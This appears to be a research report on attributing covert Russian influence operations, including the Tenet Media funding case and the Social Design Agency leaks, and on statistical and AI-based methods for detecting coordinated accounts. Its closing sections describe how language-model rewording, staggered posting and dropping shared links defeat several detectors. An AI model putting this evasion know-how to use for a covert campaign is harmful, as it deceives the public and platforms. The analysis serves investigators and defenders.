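In 2021, while one founder was making videos for RT under contract, the two founders called RT "the Russians" in private messages. On 27 May 2023, one of them wrote of asking "the russians" about hiring a producer. Two days later, the same founder told the producer that a list of responsibilities had gone to "the investors" for approval. In August, one of Grigoriann's representatives approved the hire. "The Russians" and "the investors" were therefore very probably the same people, not the marketing firm.

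That still leaves doubt about RT, because someone could use the phrase for a broadcaster in 2021 and for a private Russian investor in 2023. A month earlier, on 28 April, the same founder had written that the "french" had clarified who would own the channel. This may have been shorthand for the cover story, or the founder may have believed in a French investor in April and no longer done so by late May.

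On 11 September 2023, the other founder complained in the investor's channel that an invoice had gone unpaid for two weeks. Forty-three minutes later, with no reply, the first founder searched Google for "time in Moscow", where it was 4:50 a.m. The investor was supposedly a banker in Paris, so waiting for his reply was no reason to check the time in Moscow. The founder may have been checking whether Kalashnikov, who was also in the channel, was awake, but Kalashnikov was supposedly an editor and the question was about money. Together, the messages and the search justify high confidence that the founders thought the money was Russian, and moderate confidence that they knew it was RT's. They are not evidence of what the commentators knew, because none of them was in that channel.

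### Who chose the videos

Between January and June 2024, Afanasyeva gave Tenet's producers links to about 841 clips, around five a day, and they routinely published them. If they published every one, her clips made up about two-fifths of the nearly 2,000 videos Tenet posted. One producer thought a clip of an American commentator visiting a Russian grocery store felt like "overt shilling", but agreed to post it after hearing that a founder wanted it published.

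Any owner of a media company might choose its clips, but a request Afanasyeva made on 23 March 2024 is harder to explain commercially. The day before, attackers had killed about 145 people at a Moscow music venue, and ISIS had claimed responsibility. Afanasyeva asked for one of the commentators to focus on "the Ukraine/U.S. angle", and the founder reported back that a commentator was "happy to cover it". The indictment doesn't establish whether the commentator did so, or who he thought was asking.

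There is good evidence that RT's employees directed Tenet's own channels, but very little that they directed the commentators' shows. When Afanasyeva wanted the commentators to share Tenet's clips every day, the founder pointed out that their contracts did not require it.

### Doppelganger's invoices and meeting notes

In the Doppelganger case, too, the money trail ended at an intermediary. The FBI traced the cryptocurrency that paid for many of the fake news domains to an exchange account held by a man with Russian identity papers. When US investigators interviewed him in March 2024, he said he moved money for people he did not know. The U.S. Department of Justice affidavit of September 2024 goes beyond him by relying on internal papers of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor.

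The most convincing papers are routine business records. The agency had at least 27 translation invoices that list the translated files by name. Six file names on an invoice of 18 December 2023 match articles on the copies of The Washington Post's and Fox News's sites, including "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles". An outsider could copy a headline from a website, but would have little reason to pay for its translation. Investigators also found from cookies, small files that a website leaves in a browser, that somebody had used the same device for an agency employee's email and for the account of Journalisten Freikorps, a supposedly independent German outlet.

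The FBI agent had to interpret initials in Ilya Gambashidze's meeting notes to connect the agency to the Kremlin. The agent reads "AP" as the Presidential Administration, "SVK" as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, and "SAZ" as Sofia Zakharova, another Kremlin official. The context supports these readings, since SVK appears in the notes as the person whose approval counts.

The affidavit also makes a much weaker inference. The operators reached one rented server through another, in at least three layers, which the agent considers typical of state-sanctioned work. But criminals also hide this way, and some of the IP addresses came from suppliers who serve criminals.

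### Real people in the agency's plans

The agency's papers often mention influencers, but they use the word in several senses. A plan called "U.S. Social Media Influencers Network" consisted of 200 Twitter accounts, four for each state. Fictitious activists fronted the active half, and the plan involved no real influencers.

Reprints from Ukrainian commentators and media would have made up 90% of a proposed website for Ukrainian readers. The commentators would not have been hired, but each would have had a separate section designed to look as if he or she wrote for the site. A commentator's name on such a website is therefore not evidence of a deal.

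Other passages describe recruitment. According to the notes of one meeting, a participant reported that Kiriyenko was "not against including our influencers abroad". The notes of another meeting read "we need influencers! A lot of them and everywhere" and record a readiness to "wine and dine them". A plan to stir up conflict in Germany and France lists foreign influencers as a delivery channel and proposes using real and fake quotations from them. None of this is evidence that a named person was paid.

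A second leak from the agency, in 2026, contains more specific claims. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, quote chat messages from an account that a leaked spreadsheet assigns to Zakharova. In one message, sent before 23 January 2025, the sender reports that statements from two French opinion leaders are "ready", mentions Dominique Delawarde, a retired French general who died in May 2025, and sums up the topic as Russia winning and peace coming on Moscow's terms. In April 2025, the Russian state news agency TASS published an interview in which Delawarde predicted that the war would wind down "under Russian conditions". The sequence suggests that Kremlin staff knew in advance what he would say and may have arranged the interview. But he may have believed what he said, and none of the quoted messages mentions paying him.

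The same conversation concerned Paul Vallely, a retired American general. According to Zakharova's account, there were preliminary agreements with "major Israeli media outlets", a letter from his foundation was being prepared, work was under way on "the financial aspect", and the chance of success was 90%. TASS later quoted an interview with Vallely on Galey Israel, a regional radio station. Vallely told reporters that he did not recall the interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entity. The files do not establish whether he knew of any Russian involvement, or who, if anyone, was to receive money.

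The planners sometimes wanted their recruits to misidentify the client. One document describes a plan to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris, in which the perpetrators must believe they are working for a Ukrainian charity. They could therefore name the wrong sponsor even in a sincere confession.

### How reporters authenticate a leak

FinChannel reports that an anonymous source gave German reporters the first leak in 2024 and told them the agency had been hacked. Researchers at Lund University later examined more than 3,000 of the agency's documents, according to LiberoReporter (2025). The 2026 leak is much smaller, with 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, Jewish World Review reports. An anonymous source may have altered or invented some documents. Sadowski and Wahlstrom note that Russian hackers have sometimes manipulated stolen data before publishing it.

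It is better to compare a document with facts that a forger could not have known or controlled than to rely on its appearance, which proves little. The agency's reports share a red and black template with a logo, which anyone can copy, and the creation date in a file is easy to change. A language model could now write thousands of memos in a consistent house style.

Unpublished facts in leaked files may help show that the files are genuine. The 2026 files include previously unseen photographs of severed pigs' heads, taken before a group left them outside mosques and Islamic centres around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court had convicted three men of the crime. The photographs are weaker evidence now that image generators can make convincing ones.

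Later events can also confirm that a leaked file is genuine. One file contains a gloomy horoscope for Armenia's prime minister, and a similar horoscope appeared in early May 2026 on a website that the files link to the agency. The match is strong evidence that the file is genuine if reporters already had it by then, but much weaker evidence if they received it afterwards.

A second copy of a leaked record helps confirm it only if the copy has a different origin. Some of the records in the 2024 leak also appeared in the US court filing. The FBI agent swore in an affidavit that the bureau had lawfully obtained its copies before June 2024, but did not explain exactly how. If both sets came from the same hack, they count as one source.

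Insiders' reactions are further evidence that the notes are genuine. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination with the Presidential Administration*, a post on the blog gnidaproject, lists questions that Zakharova's account had sent for Gambashidze, including why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence agency. An official would be unlikely to ask this about forged notes. This argument assumes that the second leak is genuine, but the two leaks do support each other.

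Even a genuine leaked file may have come from someone outside the agency, and Laine and colleagues warn that many of the files have no clear author. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* uses the 2026 leak to link the agency to a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a flat in the Burj Khalifa. The gnidaproject team, which tracks the Russian group Storm-1516, thinks that group ran the hoax and wrote the report on it. The disagreement is about which contractor was responsible, since the report reached Zakharova either way.

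### Boasting to the paymaster

An authentic document can still be full of exaggeration. The agency reports to officials who control its funding and cannot easily tell whether it has changed anyone's mind in France or Germany, so it has good reason to count its output and to take credit for things that might have happened anyway.

One of the agency's targets was 60,000 social media comments a month across the two countries. Another was for the far-right party Alternative for Germany to reach 20% in the polls, according to pdjukes in *'Engineering Human Souls'*. If the party reached that figure, the agency could claim success whatever the cause. The agency also claimed to have created a meme about Zelensky that Elon Musk shared, FinChannel reports. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video that advertises 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks.

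The agency even used its own exposure as evidence of success. In one document, it lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, by Meta, Le Monde and others, and concludes that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". An investigator who repeats the agency's figures gives it more material for the next such report. In *Projects 2026*, a translation of one leaked plan, Khodorkovsky warns readers to treat the plan's numbers as self-reported. The agency reported pigs' heads at ten sites, as Khodorkovsky notes, while reporters counted nine.

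Plans need to be read with even more caution than results, because they may not be carried out. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents about an AI assistant for officers of Russia's security service, the FSB. The contractor never delivered the assistant.

The papers are still useful for attribution, because even exaggerated performance reports show that the contractor was reporting to a Kremlin official. Invoices and security complaints are more trustworthy than those reports, because nobody wrote them to impress a client. Recorded Future (2024) drew on the leaked files and the affidavit to attribute another operation, Undercut, to the agency. Undercut had its own accounts and servers, so a search for infrastructure shared with Doppelganger would have missed the connection.

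### What journalists can get without a warrant

Nearly everything that tied Tenet to RT came from records held by American companies. US investigators could obtain messages and login records because RT's employees used Gmail and Discord. Basic login records, unlike messages, require only a subpoena. Police can also recover messages from a seized phone, as they did in the British bribery case against the politician Nathan Gill.

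Before the indictment, journalists could have found a contributor page for one founder on RT's website. They could also have found a social media profile in which Afanasyeva called herself an RT producer, but nothing public connected her to Helena Shudra.

Doppelganger left more public traces. In July 2023, fourteen months before the affidavit, the French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, reported a technical link between Doppelganger's main news site and War on Fakes, a fake Russian fact-checking site. The War on Fakes administrator login page redirected visitors to an address belonging to the news site. The domain record also led to a Russian who had worked for ANO Dialog, an organisation supervised by the Presidential Administration. Anyone can look up domain records or view deleted pages in an internet archive.

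Public evidence of this kind can identify contractors, but it cannot show what Kiriyenko said in a meeting. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) compared the leaked files with the agency's advertising on Meta without needing a warrant. The FBI needed a warrant to get Meta's own records, which showed that Doppelganger had bought advertisements with credit cards from US financial institutions.

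American courts have little power over a Russian company that runs a chat service. The messages in the 2026 leak came from VK Teams, a Russian workplace app on which officials and contractors used names such as "Immanuel Kant". After the first leak, a security report to Zakharova described disconnecting webcams and microphones and switching to Russian-made VPNs. Such messages usually get out through an intelligence service, a hacker or an insider, and reporters see only what that source passes on. Reporters could publish the message about Vallely and "the financial aspect" but had no power to make a bank show whether any money had moved.

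## What coordination and content analysis can show about paid commentators

Getting bank records and private messages usually takes a court order or a leak, but anyone can collect what a commentator publishes. Researchers check this public material for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, or for a change in a commentator's output after payments begin.

### Finding accounts that act together

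*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard method in general form. It assumes that unconnected people behave fairly independently, so surprising overlap in their behavior needs an explanation.

The analyst first chooses a period and a type of item, such as links, hashtags, images or reposts, and counts how often each account shared each item. Posting time can also serve as the item. To find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, Pacheco and colleagues divided the day into half-hour slots and looked for accounts that kept posting in the same slots.

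Rare items then receive more weight, because two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share the day's top story. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this formula, where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item:

weight = ln(1 + N / n)

Multiplying each count by the item's weight gives every account a list of scores. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, running from 0 when the accounts share nothing to 1 when their scores are in identical proportions:

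similarity = (sum of a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

Here a and b are the two accounts' scores for the same item, and each sum runs over all items. Suppose that 1,000 accounts posted links during one week, and that three of them shared the following:

| Link | Accounts sharing it | Weight | Shares by A | Shares by B | Shares by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 500 | 1.099 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
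| Less common | 100 | 2.398 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare | 10 | 4.615 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the raw counts, A looks most like C, with a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for A and B. With the weights, the similarity of A and C drops to 0.61, while that of A and B stays at 0.86 (26.1 divided by 30.2) because A and B both shared the rare link.

Even 0.86 means little until the analyst knows what chance would produce, since busy accounts overlap a great deal by accident. Silva and colleagues estimate this by keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly fixed while shuffling who shared what. They make 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels and calculate:

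p = (1 + draws at least as similar as the real pair) / (1 + all draws)

If 99 draws were at least as similar as the real pair, p would be about 0.001. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so chance alone would usually have made the more active accounts even more alike.

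The analyst keeps the links that would be unlikely to arise by chance and looks for clusters, groups of accounts that are all connected directly or through other accounts. Pacheco and colleagues had used a cruder cut-off, keeping the most similar 0.5% of pairs in two of their five case studies. Even a strict threshold lets through some coincidental links. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so as many as 500 or so could fall below 0.001 by chance.

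### What a cluster proves

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that the platform had linked to six states, mixed with control accounts that had posted on related topics at similar times. On average, their best version ranked a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account about 75% of the time. Results varied widely between operations, from 100% for a Venezuelan operation and 97% for the Cuban one to 34% for one of the Iranian operations, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

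These results also exclude accounts that shared little. Only about half of the roughly 10,000 operation accounts had shared enough to be ranked, and in one Iranian operation 9% had.

The accounts in a cluster found by the method may be acting together openly. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections consisted of 404 accounts posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president about gun deaths. In tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group targeted by Russian-linked disinformation, one cluster defended the group and another attacked it. Pacheco and colleagues warn that their method does not establish intent or authenticity.

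A sudden burst of similar posts can also be spontaneous. After the Tenet indictment, X users began accusing Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, of serving Russia, with hashtags such as #PierrePutin. Posts with these hashtags rose from 11 in two weeks to 1,475 in a single day, posted by 519 users. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* (2024) found too little evidence to say that bots or a small group had manufactured the surge, and no evidence for the accusation itself.

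Claims that states coordinate with each other need a particularly good comparison group, because two operations may share material only because they follow the same news or have the same allies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. Silva and colleagues cite a later reassessment, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025), to show that suitable controls can change such conclusions.

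### Why Tenet's six commentators would not stand out

Tenet hired Matt Christiansen, Tayler Hansen, Benny Johnson, Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Lauren Southern, all of whom appeared under their own names. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which covers operations in which "the use of fake accounts is central".

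Six people are also too few for this method. Silva and colleagues drop any item that fewer than ten accounts shared, so a link that only these six shared would be excluded before the analysis began. An analyst could lower the threshold, but would then probably find many unpaid podcasters who covered the same court cases and invited the same guests.

The lack of a common script is a bigger obstacle to this method than the video format. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applies the same weights and cosine similarity to TikTok, and includes a cluster of accounts with identical hashtag sequences. The method would therefore suit the Romanian campaign in which about 130 TikTok accounts followed one script, although it would not identify who paid for the script. Tenet's commentators, however, had no common script. They talked in their own words for an average of 32 minutes a video,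 according to *Outsourcing an Information Operation* (Kurek, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

Tenet came closest to a detectable pattern when Elena Afanasyeva, the RT producer, pressed the commentators to share its clips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, she complained in February 2024, under the name "Helena Shudra", that three of them had shared none of Tenet's raw videos on X and that a fourth had shared only one that week. She wanted each of them to share at least one a day. Six days later she repeated the request as "Victoria Pesti", supposedly a member of the investor's team.

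If all six commentators had complied, their accounts might have formed a small cluster around the same little-known clips. But the cluster would have led an investigator only to Tenet, whose website already listed the six as its talent.

### Comparing commentators before and after payment

For a handful of real people, it makes more sense to ask whether payment changed what they published. A plain before-and-after comparison cannot answer this, because the news changes too. Difference in differences deals with the problem by subtracting the change among similar commentators whom nobody paid:

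effect = (paid after − paid before) − (unpaid after − unpaid before)

Suppose researchers take 200 episodes from each group in each period and count how many repeat a narrative that the suspected sponsor favours:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| Unpaid | 8% | 17% | +9 points |

The narrative became more than twice as common among both paid and unpaid commentators. The estimated effect of payment is 3 percentage points.

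Even that may be noise. If the episodes are independent, the standard error is:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 200] ≈ 0.049

The 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 12. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 episodes per group in each period. In practice it would take more, because hosts tend to repeat their opinions, so the episodes are not independent.

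The method also assumes that, without the payment, both groups would have changed by the same amount. A big news event can break this assumption if one group cares more about the event. Audience taste can also break it, since commentators drop subjects that do badly. St. Denis (2024) reported in *Inside the Russian Political Influence Campaign in Canada* that Southern told a Canadian parliamentary committee her videos on Canadian topics performed poorly. A host who noticed this might move to other subjects without a sponsor asking.

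A subtler difficulty arises when sponsors hire people who already agree with them. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, which matters because the groups can start far apart. In *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), a study of the EU's 2022 ban on Russian outlets, Twitter users who had engaged with those outlets were already producing three to four times as much pro-Russian content as other users.

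The calculation does not remove a difference in the direction the two groups were already moving. If a sponsor picks commentators who are already moving towards its position, they will probably keep moving after it hires them, and the calculation will count that movement as an effect of the payment. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups' trends over several periods before the hiring. Payment can also have an effect when a commentator's content stays the same, because it may keep them on a subject they would otherwise have lost interest in.

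Money may also change how much a commentator publishes rather than the opinions they express. Southern received $275,000 for her Tenet work and spent $175,000 of it on researchers, a videographer, an assistant, studio space and travel. She told the committee that the deal made it easier to produce better videos more often. If a commentator goes from 100 episodes a year to 200 and a fifth still repeat the sponsor's narrative, comparing percentages shows no effect, even though the number of such episodes has doubled from 20 to 40.

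### Did Tenet's commentators change?

Aengus Bridgman and Jean-Romain Roy ran the closest published test, which is part of the Canadian Digital Media Research Network's report. They collected 4,290 episodes of five podcasts by Pool, Rubin and Johnson, from January 2020 to September 2024. For comparison, they used 9,021 episodes of six other American right-wing shows, including Ben Shapiro's and Candace Owens's, and 3,145 episodes of nine centrist or centre-left podcasts from three countries.

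The researchers searched the transcripts for words such as "Ukraine" and "Putin" and found about 28,000 passages. They used one language model, GPT-4o, to check each passage for five broad pro-Russian narratives, and a second, Llama 3.1, to check whether the passage supported or refuted the narrative. They counted a passage only if both models agreed.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the podcasts of the future Tenet commentators gave Russia about four times as much airtime as the other right-wing shows did. After the invasion, pro-Russian narratives became much more common on all the right-wing shows, especially those of the future Tenet commentators. Bridgman and Roy found no further increase after Tenet launched in November 2023. They concluded that RT's employees had most likely chosen the commentators for their large audiences and consistent pro-Russian messages.

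The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Comparing 2021 with 2024 would probably show a positive effect even after subtracting the other right-wing shows' increase, because the future Tenet commentators had reacted more strongly to the invasion. That reaction came about a year before Tenet's founder first approached any of them for the supposed investor.

The launch date is also an imperfect dividing line. The founder contacted two commentators in February 2023, nine months before the launch, so any change they made in those months to win or keep the deal would be counted in the "before" period. Bridgman and Roy compared averages across three periods and did not calculate a formal difference-in-differences estimate, but a large jump at the launch should still have been visible.

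The study's measure of pro-Russian content is broad. It includes criticism of the military-industrial complex, complaints about media bias, and objections to the cost of supporting Ukraine, which are views many Americans hold for domestic reasons. It also counts what guests said. The study describes the cross-check between two models but gives no error rate against human coders. If the models consistently caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, a true change of 4 points would appear as 3. Errors that differed between shows could bias the result in either direction.

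Tenet mainly paid for videos on its own channel, while most of the podcasts in the study were the commentators' separate shows. The finding is good evidence that the money did not make Pool, Rubin and Johnson noticeably more pro-Russian in general, but it is weaker evidence about their work for Tenet.

### What Tenet published

No Tenet videos predate the payments, so researchers can only compare the channel's videos with other people's. Bridgman and Roy analysed all 560 videos on its channel on Rumble, a video platform popular with the American right. When these videos discussed Russia, they repeated pro-Russian narratives about as often as other right-wing podcasts did. They more often repeated two specific narratives, that Western governments neglect their own citizens and that Western media manipulate information. But the channel had only about 200 passages on Russia, too few for firm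 conclusions about individual themes.

Kurek and colleagues transcribed the same 560 videos and sorted them into nine topics, covering subjects such as crime, gender, Canada and the presidential race. None of the topics has Russia or Ukraine among its most typical words. The transcripts needed a lot of checking because about 80 were poor on the first attempt, and the software sometimes inserted repeated phrases that nobody had spoken.

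Tenet looks even less distinctive when compared with bigger outlets. In *Worried about the Russians dividing America?*, Allen used a language model to compare 813 of Tenet's YouTube videos with 565 of Tucker Carlson's and a random sample of 500 from Fox News. Russia came up in 8.1% of Tenet's videos, 18.9% of Fox's and 23.5% of Carlson's. Some of Tenet's videos favoured Russian interests, but another ridiculed Putin. Allen found no significant difference between the three on an index of polarising language.

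This fits the prosecutors' description of the views in Tenet's videos as "not uniform". They argue that the videos' topics often suited Russia's interest in amplifying American divisions. That may well be why RT paid for the videos, but arguments about crime and gender are so common in the US that they are almost no evidence of a foreign sponsor. Anyone screening for coverage of Russia would have looked at Carlson and Fox before Tenet.

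The studies probably also miss the material RT's employees controlled most directly. Allen's 813 transcripts exclude YouTube Shorts, and the Rumble channel had only 560 videos, mostly the commentators' shows. Many of the roughly 841 clips Afanasyeva supplied were presumably short videos that neither collection covers.

A study of the clips would need a different comparison, such as whether clips on Tenet's accounts had appeared earlier, or at nearly the same time, on channels already linked to RT. Such matches might exist, because the indictment alleges that Kostiantyn Kalashnikov managed several covert RT outlets in the United States. However, the founder described the clips as "viral content that's floating around", and many unconnected accounts would have posted the same ones. The coordination method could help because it gives more weight to a match on an obscure clip than to a match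 on a famous one.

Researchers could run a more precise test using dated instructions, such as Afanasyeva's request of 23 March 2024 about the Moscow music venue attack. They could compare what Tenet's commentators and similar unpaid commentators said about the attack in the hours before and after her message. But they know when she sent it only because prosecutors obtained the message, so the test could help measure the instruction's effect but could not have uncovered the instruction itself.

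### Detecting undisclosed paid posts

Advertising researchers have tried to tell from the content of a single post whether it was paid for. Programs that look for coupon codes or tags such as #ad produce few false positives but have trouble detecting less explicit promotions, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025). Some later systems combine a post's wording with its images and the influencer's social connections, as *Computational Studies in Influencer Marketing* (2025) describes.

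Many of these systems learn from advertisements that influencers have disclosed, then search for similar posts without a disclosure. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024), the models trained on German posts missed advertisements more often than they wrongly flagged other posts. For *Closing the Loop* (2023), researchers labelled 1,283 posts by hand and judged 654 to be sponsored, about 92% of which had no disclosure. Older models did very badly on the undisclosed posts, and GPT-3.5 did best. Language models have improved greatly since, but *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites recent work in which their performance fell markedly on ambiguous posts.

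Paid political commentary is harder to recognise than product advertising. A disclosed advertisement usually names a brand and often offers a discount, but a paid political opinion need not do either. Researchers also have very few confirmed examples to learn from. The Tenet videos are one set, but a model trained on them might just learn to recognise Benny Johnson's sign-off, "It's your boy Benny", and would have trouble telling a secret state sponsor from an ordinary commercial one.

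When paid cases are rare, a much larger share of accusations will be false. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* cites an estimate that 17.7% of influencers' posts without a declaration are sponsored. Among 10,000 such posts, a detector that catches 80% of paid cases and wrongly flags 5% of unpaid ones would flag about 1,416 correctly and 412 wrongly, so 77% of its flags would be correct. If 10 of 2,000 political commentators take covert payment, as in the earlier worked example, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 100 unpaid commentators, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

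## How AI-generated text and personas change the behavioural evidence

Methods for finding coordinated accounts look for repetition, which used to be hard for influence operations to avoid. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same human-written message. A language model can now reword that message for each account at almost no cost.

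AI can also reduce the number of people an influence operation has to pay. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person each week. The company had to pay all of them, and any of them could have talked to a reporter. A few people with a language model could match that output, so investigators would have fewer wages to trace and fewer potential witnesses.

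### What disappears and what remains

| Evidence | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mistakes that hint at the writer's native language | Fluent text, sometimes with instructions to the model left in it |
| Wording | The same text on many accounts | Different wording, but often the same message |
| Profile photos | Stolen pictures that an image search can find | Invented faces, sometimes the same one on many channels |
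| Staff | Many people who know about the work | Fewer people, but an AI company may hold records of what they asked for |
| Money | Wages | Payments for servers or AI subscriptions |
| Timing | Posts during the operators' office hours | Automated posts at any hour, which may still be synchronised |
| Websites | Shared servers and batches of new domains | No change |

CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news websites, uses AI heavily but still leaves plenty of evidence on its servers. Recorded Future treats CopyCop as another name for Storm-1516, the Russian group known for staged videos, while some other researchers use "CopyCop" only for the group's websites.

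Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 35 sites for American readers that the CopyCop network registered on 29 January 2025. Most used Cloudflare, a service that hides a site's real address, but Recorded Future was almost certain that they all shared one rented server. The same server led to a group of fake fact-checking sites. One of those had a Russian IP address that almost certainly also served the personal projects of John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow.

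Language models did not hide these links and may have created more of them, because an operator who can fill hundreds of websites with articles also has to register and host the sites. In May 2024, CopyCop registered 120 sites in three days, according to Recorded Future. A year later, the network used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register clusters of French sites. An operator could avoid such patterns by spreading the purchases over many months and suppliers, but AI-written articles do not make that easier.

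Operators are also changing how their accounts behave. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Over that time the accounts halved their output and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian ones also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. The company thinks the operators are probably using AI for translation and images rather than to produce more posts. However, it studied only accounts that persisted, so part of the change may come from X removing the clumsiest ones.

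### Matching meaning instead of wording

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much AI helps an operator hide by planting invented campaigns in real data and testing whether standard detectors could find them. The data consisted of about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly news and commentary channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. The invented campaigns existed only in the researchers' files.

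Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For every channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers ran 20 versions, which differed in wording, timing, links and other features.

The percentages below show how often a detector ranked a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one (50% is chance).

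| What the detector looks for | Campaigns that leave this trace | Campaigns that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% (copied posts) | 36–53% (reworded posts) |
| The same link | 100% (shared link) | About chance (no link) |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 95–97% (all within five minutes) | 42–54% (spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 86–93% (reworded, but with distinctive names) | 74–80% (no distinctive names) |
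| Similar meaning | 100% (four story posts a day) | 87–94% (one vague story post a day) |

Rewording the posts, staggering them and dropping the link were enough to defeat the detectors that looked for identical text, synchronised posting and shared links. None of these changes takes extra work with a language model.

The detector for similar meaning is harder to fool. It turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It then counts pairs of posts that appeared within six hours of each other and whose lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. This method found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, including the bilingual ones.

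The 87–94% figure for the quiet campaigns is not much use in practice, because an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

This happens because the detector divides the number of matches between two channels by their typical output, then adds up each channel's five strongest ties. A channel with four story posts and ten other posts a day would score about 1.4 (5 × 4/14) if every story post matched one from each of five partners. With only one story post a day, the score would fall to 0.45 (5 × 1/11). In a week of real data, a tenth of the ordinary channels scored above 0.44, so the score doesn't distinguish a quiet campaign from them.

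At the threshold that caught eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged about 17% of the ordinary channels, or some 32 out of 195. It wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies look alike even without coordinating. A platform that removed every channel above the threshold would therefore silence some political communities far more than others.

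Real operators might be even harder to detect, since they can use old accounts and have people edit the posts. But an investigator would also have evidence that these detectors did not use, such as who registered a linked website.

### When ordinary users write with AI too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well. The detector for similar meaning could barely detect a campaign that it had found perfectly in the real data, with a result of about 60%. Ordinary channels now looked coordinated too, with a median score of 6.1 compared with 0.14 in the real data.

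Real platforms could move in this direction as more people write with AI, but probably not as far. In the simulation, one model played all 100 ordinary channels and reacted to the same headlines, while real people use different models and have their own reasons for posting. The campaign channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so their story posts made up a smaller share of their output.

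Another simulation produced the opposite result. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had a language model run 50 accounts on an imitation of X. Ten of the accounts had the task of promoting a candidate and a hashtag, with no instructions on how to coordinate. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for the other accounts, and their reposts overlapped about three times as much. When the agents knew who their teammates were, 96% of what they reposted came from within the group.

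These agents had no instruction to hide. The ordinary accounts were also more varied, because the researchers based them on real Twitter users with opposing politics. So how hard coordination is to see depends on how discreet the operator is and how much the ordinary users resemble one another, not on the use of AI alone.

A campaign is even harder to distinguish from its audience when it persuades people. In some of the *TeleTwin* simulations, ordinary channels could read the campaign's posts, and 10 to 15 of these channels began to repeat its story in their own words. The detector then wrongly flagged several of them. An investigator could likewise wrongly flag a commentator who repeats a state's story because he believes it.

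Combining several signals helps but does not remove this problem. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combined four measures: variety of vocabulary, bursts of posting, repeated phrases and similarity of meaning. The pro-Russian channel Rybar scored high on similarity of meaning but ranked last overall, largely because it writes in Russian and shares few phrases with English-language channels. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian aggregator, ranked first in four of the six periods studied, but aggregators relay other people's news quickly, so it would look coordinated whether or not it was.

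### Instructions left in the articles

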